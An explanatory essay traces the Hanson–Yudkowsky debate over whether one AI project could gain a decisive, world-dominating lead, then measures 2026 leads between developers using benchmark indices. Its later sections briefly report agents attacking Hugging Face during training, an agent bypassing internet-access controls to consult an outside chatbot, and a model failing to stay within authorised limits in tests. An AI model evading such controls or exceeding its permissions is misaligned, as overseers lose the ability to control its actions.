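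Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which has found a promising set of such tools and plans to spend millions improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will use its main improvements only to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to enter and dominate most industries. The potential payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, but Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

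The closest real case he knew was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had a skilled team and understood what computers could do years before most people. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

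Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled through time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's case is an imperfect test of UberTool, though, because he showed his work to the whole profession and never tried to beat it.

A reader's comment reproduced in *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* offered the atomic bomb of August 1945 as an UberTool that had worked. The bomb shows that a closed project can suddenly gain great power, which Hanson had already granted. But nobody used atomic bombs to design better ones, so the Manhattan Project did not get ahead of its rivals by improving its own tools.

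### Why a closed project might fall behind

Hanson (1999) had made the general case against closed projects nine years earlier in *Dreams of Autarky*, arguing that futurists expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. For most of history a small tribe made nearly everything it needed, but a modern factory buys parts from distant suppliers, who buy materials from still more distant ones. The gains from specialising far outweigh the cost of transport. Hanson suspected that people who imagined independent space colonies or world-beating laboratories were unconsciously picturing such a tribe.

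Hanson called the laboratory scenario a "local singularity". It requires an area of technology in which progress depends only on advances in that area, and a small group that can keep producing those advances at will. Progress in that area must also be enough to take over the world. He thought no technology had yet met these conditions. Chips, for example, keep getting harder to shrink, and the industry has kept shrinking them because a richer world can spend more on the problem.

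He thought even Drexler's nanotechnology would fall short. Manufacturing accounted for about 15 percent of the economy, and its machines and buildings for only about 5 percent. Control over individual atoms would directly make only the machines and buildings cheap. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also require automating quality control, waste handling and repairs, which needed much better AI than anyone had.

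When Hanson posted the essay to the Extropians list in September 1999, Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a major corporation, and more likely a large country. He thought a small laboratory could manage it only if AI was already doing much of the design work when the first assembler arrived. Hanson called this fair enough and revised his text. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about AI, and not much about nanotechnology.

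In *Two draft papers*, a message of June 2006, Hanson wrote that an AI could improve quickly on its own only if it found a far more effective way to produce knowledge and could share knowledge internally vastly more easily than with outsiders. People already have a modest version of the second advantage, because ideas move more easily within one mind than between two. But one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy that most innovation still comes from shared ideas. Hanson concluded that the AI's advantage would have to be enormous.

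The comparison with a single head is less convincing for an AI that can run as a million copies. A company with a million digital researchers has a large workforce of its own, and those researchers might pass work to one another with very little effort. But copies of one system would share its blind spots, so they might add much less than a million different people would.

### Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure

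Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world. He explained why with the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose someone runs it on itself and it becomes 20 percent faster. It can now find a few more improvements in the same time, but each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before, so the total rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never passes 25.

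He thought Engelbart's tools were even weaker than the compiler because they didn't help with the hardest work. A word processor helps people cut and paste, but they still have to think of good sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing came from using a typewriter, a hoped-for 20 percent gain would be 2 percent.

A small closed team also gains little overall from making its own people more productive. Yudkowsky wrote that if a company creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its people 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent, because the other 99 percent still arrives from outside at the usual rate. This is close to Hanson's own argument, and Yudkowsky accepted it for any company that relies on human engineers.

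Yudkowsky thought it would fail if UberTool were itself a mind. The company could then automate more and more of the thinking it used to get from outside, and its improvements would apply to a growing share of its progress. He asked readers to imagine that every click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by a point.

The nearest thing to such a mind at the time was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and could rewrite them, including its rules for writing rules. It became champion of Traveller, a space-battle game, without having played a human before. Then it ran out of useful improvements. Yudkowsky said it lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people search for ideas efficiently. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts, for reasons Hanson found plausible. EURISKO's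 failure could therefore mean that AI needed either a better design or much more knowledge.

### Making everything in-house

Yudkowsky also argued that a project becomes harder to catch as it brings more of its supply chain in-house. He thought that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because nobody then had the factories to make more. But a machine that could copy itself and build anything from a library of finished designs might be enough.

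Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to get a self-copying machine overnight. A factory can make 25, 50 or even 99 percent of its own parts and still have to buy an expensive chip. If many countries made gradual progress towards self-copying machines, the first to succeed would face others that had nearly succeeded and still had their nuclear missiles. He was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could spread without giving anyone a sudden advantage.

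He was more worried about the period afterwards, when factories could produce a new design at once. In 2008, a laboratory's 50 percent improvement to a battery had only made the news, because somebody still had to build a plant to manufacture it. With instant manufacturing, the same result could cause a military crisis within minutes. If the researchers were uploads running 10,000 times as fast as people, a team that was 50 minutes ahead would have nearly a year of extra research time. It could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back something better.

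Hanson replied in the comments that automation need not make production local, since different groups might each automate one stage and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky countered that a typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors, even though sending information cost almost nothing. Hanson answered that nobody really knew whether future conditions would favour local production.

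### Can a belief in a race create one?

Hanson feared that talk of a decisive lead could help bring about the conflict it described. In a post called "Total Tech Wars" he observed that every new technology has winners and losers, so anyone can describe it as a war. If a large enough group believes that the other side will accept only total victory, it will stop trading and sharing, and its rivals will have to do the same. He wanted companies to seek ordinary profits and let themselves depend on one another. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

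He allowed one exception. If a single group made the last breakthrough needed for uploads when computers were already far cheaper than human workers, it could suddenly become enormously rich. If it also thought it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into military power.

Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war". A technology might give its first owner the option of taking over, he argued, whatever anybody believed or wanted. He distinguished three kinds of technology:

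1. **Smooth.** No project can dominate the others, even if nobody shares anything.
2. **Steep.** A project that keeps its advances can pull ahead as its gains build on one another. If the projects share, each controls too little of the progress to dominate.
3. **Full of cliffs.** Even if the projects share everything until a certain day, one of them may then make a discovery that lets it take over. A project might also stop sharing, keep watching what the others publish, and still win.

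Expectations can decide the outcome only if the technology is steep. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably steep, but that AI was full of cliffs. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky would need a very good argument to claim that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

Towards the end of the debate, Hanson traced this disagreement to the difference between an AI's architecture, or basic design, and its content, the many small pieces of knowledge that make the design useful. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers follow common standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A lone project would need a series of powerful architectural insights to do that. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and Hanson thought even this would be far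 from enough. In his experience, AI researchers kept rearranging a few old designs in systems that had far too little content.

Yudkowsky expected AIs to have difficulty sharing what they had learned. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would store what they learned in different forms, so a developer would usually find it easier to let a new AI learn about apples for itself than to transfer the knowledge from another. Hanson thought this described academics, who get credit for new designs, better than companies, which work hard to be compatible.

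A few deep insights could give a project a bigger lead than thousands of small improvements. They would also be easier to steal, since one departing employee could remember them all, so Sandberg's 1999 worry about leaks would fully apply. Thousands of small improvements are harder to steal, but no single company is likely to make most of them.

### Kokotajlo's case for hoarding

Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that a lead of months could be worth thirty years of ordinary progress, but a project would still have to get such a lead and keep it. Sceptics said a project could do this only if it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered in 2019 with a simple model in which every project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones. If 1,000 ideas are public and the leader has 100 secret ones while its nearest rival has 50, the leader has the most ideas to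 use, even if it produces only a small share of the world's new ideas.

A secretive project would still have to prevent leaks. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought one company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. He also expected AI research to speed up much more than spying, because spying still depends on people infiltrating organisations.

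The project would also need money while it sold nothing. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing about a billion dollars a year and had never made a profit. Kokotajlo concluded that a parent company, investors or a government could fund a leading project for about five years. In his scenario the leading companies "go quiet", and the front-runner's one-year lead shrinks to six months through spying, sales and leaks. He thought this might still be enough, because research would be going so fast that six months would equal 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. He miscalculated that range, because at the speed-ups he assumed, of ten to a hundred times, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It would reach the thirty years he thought decisive only if research went at least sixty times as fast.

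Readers raised several objections when he posted the argument. One was that a company that sells its technology can spend the income on more research, while one that hoards it must rely on patrons. In a very fast-growing economy, a patron who was rich at the start might be relatively poor three years later. This was a stronger version of Sandberg's point about investors. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Another reader pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, so a leader may not have to choose between hoarding and trading.

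Another objection was that an AI project would be far smaller than the great powers Kokotajlo had compared with the world to get the figure of thirty years. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and it would have to double in size about seventeen times to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and ruled it three years later.

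One reader doubted the example of Germany in 1939 attacking the world of 1910. The reader argued that the German army would have lost its foreign suppliers, and that the Europe of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel to keep its tanks running. This was Hanson's point about interdependence applied to war. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out, but conceded he might be wrong.

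### What was the mistake?

A different objection changed Kokotajlo's mind. In January 2021, almost a year and a half after the original post, he wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose Alder knows 300 ideas that Birch does not, and Birch learns 100 new ideas a year, 90 of them from public research. Alder is three years ahead. Now suppose all research becomes ten times as fast, so Birch learns 1,000 ideas a year. Alder also discovers slightly more than Birch does, and its secret advantage grows from 300 ideas to 330. Birch can learn 330 ideas in four months, so Alder's lead has shrunk from three years to four months even though its advantage in ideas has grown.

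Kokotajlo had wanted Alder to start with a three-year lead and still have it once research was ten times as fast. To do this, Alder would need 3,000 secret ideas instead of 330, so keeping its lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

He still thought that a lead of between about four months and three years could be decisive once progress was that fast, and that leads of this length were fairly common in technology. But after correcting the mistake, he no longer had a reason to expect such a lead to last. When a reader told him that the core claim had survived, he agreed that a gradual takeoff could still give someone a decisive advantage. But he thought his argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because leads shrink automatically to the extent that many projects share in the progress.

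The exception is a company that does a large part of the research itself. Kokotajlo thought that 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. If such a company keeps all its results secret and can also use the other 70 percent, which everyone else shares, its rivals need ten years to learn what it learns in seven. After two years it is about ten months ahead. With 10 percent of the research it would be less than three months ahead, and with 1 percent about a week. If all research became ten times as fast after those first two years, the rivals of the company with 30 percent would need only about a month to learn everything it knew at that point. But as long as it kept its share, it would also build up secret results ten times as fast, and after two more years it would be about eleven months ahead.

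But the calculation depends on the rivals continuing to publish. If three companies each do 30 percent of the research and all keep it secret, each has only its own 30 percent and the 10 percent that is public, so none of them gets ahead. Secrecy therefore works best for a company whose competitors publish, and those competitors have good reason to stop publishing once they notice.

### How AI was actually built

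Neither side of the 2008 debate predicted the method that worked. In one post Yudkowsky recalled someone asking whether he was using neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells. He had replied "emphatically not", because he thought people should understand intelligence before building it. Hanson thought well of Cyc and said that expecting human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design was "pure fantasy". By 2026 the leading AI systems were large neural networks that had learned mostly from enormous amounts of text, and their makers understood only part of how they worked.

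Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about learning. A fairly simple design acquired more common sense from data than Cyc gained from decades of typed-in facts. But the data was mostly human writing, and Hanson had said in the same discussion that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knew. Companies found a much easier way to do this than he had expected.

Hanson was more accurate about sharing. Most leading language models use some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and competitors soon adopted. Most developers also buy chips from the same few suppliers, as Engelbart would have had to. AI content has also proved easier to share than Yudkowsky expected. Many companies start from a model that another developer has trained and released, and a developer can train its own model on the answers of a better one. His example of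 computers that do their own hard calculations is also out of date, since chatbots usually run on specialised processors in distant data centres.

In 2008 Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor is ahead of the rest. In AI in 2026, common designs, leaks and shared suppliers keep competitors close together, while unequal budgets and successes that fund later ones widen the gaps. Hanson also noted that when there are more competitors, the best is usually less far ahead of the second best but further ahead of the average. Only a handful of companies can pay for the largest models, so the gap between the top two could be wider than in a crowded industry.

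The companies both hoard and trade their advances. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it sold access to the model but withheld its size and the details of its training. A company that does this earns income from its technology, so it avoids much of the financial penalty that Hanson and Kokotajlo's critics expected a closed project to pay. It can also use its best models in its own research before it sells them. This is closer to UberTool than anything Engelbart did, though the company still relies on outsiders for chips and electricity.

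Leaks may be a bigger problem than Kokotajlo expected in 2019. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that security experts at major AI laboratories had told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated those laboratories. If that is right, a project can hide its methods from its customers but not from a rival state. He still thought that between one and five companies might end up controlling the AIs that make almost all important decisions.

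Hanson and Yudkowsky have never agreed on who won their debate. They debated in person in June 2011, and the argument revived in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player in the world by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since a simple design had quickly overtaken centuries of human knowledge. Hanson thought that success at one board game showed little about AI in general. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) observed that people have usually waited for concrete examples before working out how to control powerful new things. He wrote that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars.

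The history up to 2026 favours Hanson's view of how AI progress spreads while human researchers do most of the research. It is much weaker evidence about the case Yudkowsky cared about most, in which an AI does nearly all of its own research and no longer needs outside ideas. A company with such an AI would produce most of the advances it used, so publication by others would matter far less. It would still need more chips, unless its AI could also learn to do more with the ones it had.

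Kokotajlo has since argued for less secrecy. According to Lawfare, he co-wrote a plan called "AI 2040" in which the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither would feel forced to race.

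## How large are the leads between AI developers now?

The best public measurements put the leading AI companies within weeks or a few months of one another. The best models that anyone can download are roughly four to seven months behind them. These figures come from tests of models that outsiders can use, so a company could have a larger lead that nobody else can see.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

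Many of the figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which came up earlier in estimates of how much AI research speeds itself up. Epoch AI builds the index from many benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each model a score between 0 and 1. A single benchmark wouldn't be enough, because the best models of 2026 would all score about the same on an easy one, and the models of 2023 would all have scored close to zero on a very hard one.

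For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to the score it should get. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch estimates these numbers together, using models that took the same tests to work out which tests are harder.

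Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 percent, and one at 155 should score 73 percent. Models at 170 and 175 are also five points apart, but their scores should be nearly the same, at about 98 and 99 percent.

Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds tests, so an unchanged model's score can change. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in a table from May 2026 and 161.7 in September.

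### Who is ahead?

Epoch AI published scores for every major developer, based on data from 1 September 2026. The table lists each company's best model, with the range that Epoch thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing its true score.

| Company | Best model | Score | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
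| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were practically tied. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the seven points between first and eighth place represent about six months of progress. The best recent model from the French company Mistral, released in April, had 142.5 points, which put Mistral almost a year and a half behind Anthropic.

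Two days later OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which is listed at 167 points on Epoch's page for the model, 4.5 more than Claude Fable 5, or nearly four months of progress. But Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, had Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points. The comparisons may differ partly because Epoch's table did not include Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released only on 1 September. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, so on that index any lead OpenAI had gained in the first week of September was gone.

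The lead changes often. In a July 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for 352 days before Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days. Epoch counts any new high score as a change of leader, even if the increase is well within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

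The typical lead of seven weeks is for a single model, though, and a company stays in first place when its own newer model takes the lead. Epoch's September list also has 17 leaders over this period, but only nine of them took first place from another company. Four OpenAI models led in turn from April to November 2025, about seven months, and another four led from December 2025 until Anthropic's Fable 5 arrived in June 2026. OpenAI has therefore twice held first place for about half a year, though often by a small margin.

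Globaia, an organisation that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories and puts the best score "today" at 174. Its page is undated and gives GPT-4 122 points, compared with 126 in Epoch's September table, so the 174 may not be comparable with the scores above.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States, though some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

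From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the world's best model, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch measured the lag from the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test was lenient, because Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

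The average difference in score was 8 points, with a range of 7 to 11. In October 2025 Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a difference of about 7 points, so open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind. Epoch thinks its figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

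The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how well models can attack computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

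AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests and no one defends the network in them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns that results on cyber tasks can't be used to judge other skills.

Most importantly, GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly. A newer result suggests they may be taking longer. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, lists GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October 2026, 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the lag has grown, but it gives no sign that the lag is still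 shrinking.

A short lag can also coincide with a large gap in capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to calculate that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 points when the best closed model scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

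### What is a lead of four months worth?

The index rises 14 to 15 points a year, so a lag of four months should correspond to a gap of about five points. Epoch measured a gap of 8 points between open and closed models, which is six or seven months of progress at that rate. Most of the mismatch comes from the lenient test behind the four-month figure. The stricter test gives a lag of six months, which corresponds to 7 to 7.5 points.

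When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of job that a model can complete half the time. If that still holds, a leader five points ahead can do jobs twice as long as its follower can, and a leader eight points ahead can do jobs three times as long. With leads of that size, if the leader's model could manage a job that takes a person 16 hours, the follower's could manage one that takes five to eight hours.

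That could be worth a great deal commercially, because a company whose model can finish a two-day job will win customers from one whose model needs help halfway through. But it is far less than the thirty years of ordinary progress that Kokotajlo thought would be decisive. The conversion also assumes that progress continues at the current rate, which Epoch AI found nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

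A model several months behind the best can still do serious harm, which limits how much safety a lead can provide. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The attacks worked even though a better American model existed, but defenders could use that model to find the weaknesses first.

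### Why public scores may understate a lead

Epoch's data from 1 September showed Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI. But by 7 August OpenAI had said that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The public scores may therefore have had the wrong company in front for almost four weeks. It is impossible to be sure, because OpenAI may have improved Astra during those weeks and Anthropic also had unreleased models.

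OpenAI has had at least two other models in 2026 that the public could not use. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts that came from a single unreleased system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). It also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Neither model can appear on a public index until outsiders can test it. Meanwhile, a company can use an unreleased model for its own research if it considers that safe, and this use matters most for extending a lead.

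A developer can also release a model with some of its abilities restricted. OpenAI says that Astra crosses the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. It planned to give these capabilities in full only to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A competitor that tests the public version will therefore see less than the full model can do.

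Anthropic did something similar in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview first to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The effects were visible to outsiders. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Yet an early version of Mythos is listed without a score in the data Epoch published with its July analysis of lead changes.

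Finally, some tests have become too easy to measure the best models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. Astra, which OpenAI ran without the usual safeguards, scored 100 percent, against 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score shows only the minimum Astra can do, because a model twice as capable would get the same score. METR has a similar problem with its time horizons, and considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

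These reasons apply to every developer that keeps models back, so they mainly make the estimates less certain and do not show that any particular company is further ahead than it looks. The second-placed company could secretly be ahead, or the difference between the top two could be much larger than the fraction of a point in Epoch's September table. But open-weight developers usually release what they have, so they are probably further behind the best closed models than the public scores suggest.

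### What closes a lead?

Followers can learn a good deal just from knowing that something works, as Sandberg argued in 1999. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, little more than four months later, and R1 is four points ahead of o1-preview in Epoch's September table. DeepSeek then published its method, so other companies could copy it.

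A follower can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. This is cheap, because the leader has already paid to discover how to produce good answers, and it is hard to prevent while the leader sells access to its model. But the copy may be much weaker at some tasks than at others. British and American government testers jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is only about five points behind the leader in Epoch's September table. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at attacking software, and suggests that distillation may explain why. One possible reason is that American companies stop their public models from answering dangerous cyber questions, so a follower has few good answers to train on. If so, restricting a model protects part of the leader's advantage as well as reducing misuse.

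Staff also carry knowledge between companies, although it's hard to separate the effect of hiring from the effect of spending. Meta is the clearest recent example. In April 2025 its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, was more than 11 points behind the leader in Epoch's September table. Meta then rebuilt its AI group under Alexandr Wang, partly by hiring researchers from its competitors. A year later its first new model, Muse Spark, was 6 points behind. Meta had roughly halved the gap, but it had also spent enormous sums on computers, which might have helped just as much.

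Theft could eliminate a lead. There is no reliable public figure for how often it happens, and successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. The best evidence available is Kokotajlo's second-hand account of the fears that laboratory security experts described to him.

Matching a known result also takes less computing power over time. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of yearly gains in software efficiency, which ranged from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 10. At those rates, a follower that is a year behind should need between 10 and 40 percent of the computing power the leader used, and one that is three months behind should need between 56 and 80 percent.

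Actual followers have sometimes needed far less computing power. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an improved R1 that scored almost exactly the same on the index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, roughly an eighth of the 3.3 × 10^25 it estimates for Claude. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored about seven points more than the original GPT-4, which was 21 months older, and took less than a sixth of the computing power to train. That implies a more ordinary rate of progress, with the computing power needed falling by a factor of at least 2.8 a year.

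The short comparison is not a sound basis for a yearly rate, since it would imply that efficiency improves several thousandfold in a year. More likely, DeepSeek already had more efficient methods than Anthropic, or had trained its model specifically to do well on public tests. It may also have learned from other companies' models. None of the estimates include the computing power that developers use for experiments, which a follower may be able to avoid by copying what worked.

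The models have also become cheaper to use. AISI found that, on tasks both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could always complete, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 a task and Anthropic's cost $12.50, at their developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with the leader's model, a user can make about 45 with the follower's. For some jobs, such as searching a large program for weaknesses, many cheap attempts may make up for a less capable model.

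### What keeps a lead open?

The leading American companies have far more computing power than most of the developers behind them. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5 in 2025, though it calls this figure speculative. It estimates that the main Chinese open-weight models of late 2025 and January 2026 each used about 4 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24, less than a tenth as much. Spending plans suggest that this advantage will last. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026).

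Training with ten times the computing power has produced a lead of only about half a year, and more computing power does not guarantee first place. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. In September 2026 Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in the world, yet Grok 4.6 was about six points behind Claude Fable 5. Computing power seems to determine which companies can compete at the front, but it is much less useful for predicting which of them will win.

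Capital also matters. A company that spends billions on each generation of models can recover from a mistake, as Meta did, while a smaller one may have to give up. This tends to keep the leading group small, though the order within it can still change.

American export controls restrict Chinese companies' purchases of the best chips. Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for a single quarter on the assumption that it would sell no data-centre chips to China (HotHardware, *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates*, 2026). Chinese developers have still stayed within about half a year of the leaders. They might have drawn level without the controls, but scarcity may also have pushed them to find more efficient methods, which help everyone when published. The controls may matter more in future if research is automated and progress depends on how many AI researchers a company has the chips to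 run.

Private data gives a more gradual advantage. A company with many customers can see where its models fail on real work and, if its terms allow, train the next version on those cases. A rival cannot download this data, but it can attract its own customers, and a cheap open-weight model is a good way to do so.

Security protects all the other advantages and is the hardest to judge from outside. To use its lead in the market, a company has to give people access to its best models, and security becomes more expensive as more employees, customers and AI agents get that access.

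### Did the pauses of 2026 use up anyone's lead?

Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to use part of its lead for safety, and several companies did slow down in 2026. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

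Even if all work stops, a two-week pause loses a developer only about half a point on Epoch's index, which is too small a change to show up there. Two weeks is an eighth of the four-month lag of open-weight models, so OpenAI's pause carried little risk of those models catching up. The risk from Anthropic was greater, since a leading model typically stays ahead for only seven weeks. But Anthropic was slowing down at about the same time, and Astra took first place on Epoch's index soon after OpenAI resumed work.

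OpenAI's second pause was more disruptive. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed controls on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI then said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, without setting a date to resume. OpenAI also gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its competitors did not wait, and Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

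These cases show that a leading company will accept some delay after a frightening incident. They are weak evidence that a company with a comfortable lead would choose to slow down for safety, because neither company had such a lead and both were reacting to something that had already gone wrong. The measured lags also limit how long such a pause could last. If every closed developer stopped for four to six months while open-weight developers continued at their usual speed, the open-weight models would roughly catch up. Catching up might take longer in practice, since open-weight developers would have no new closed models to learn from.

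Anthropic now makes the size of its lead part of its safety policy. Its earlier policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that the world may be no safer if Anthropic stops and an equally advanced but less careful company continues.

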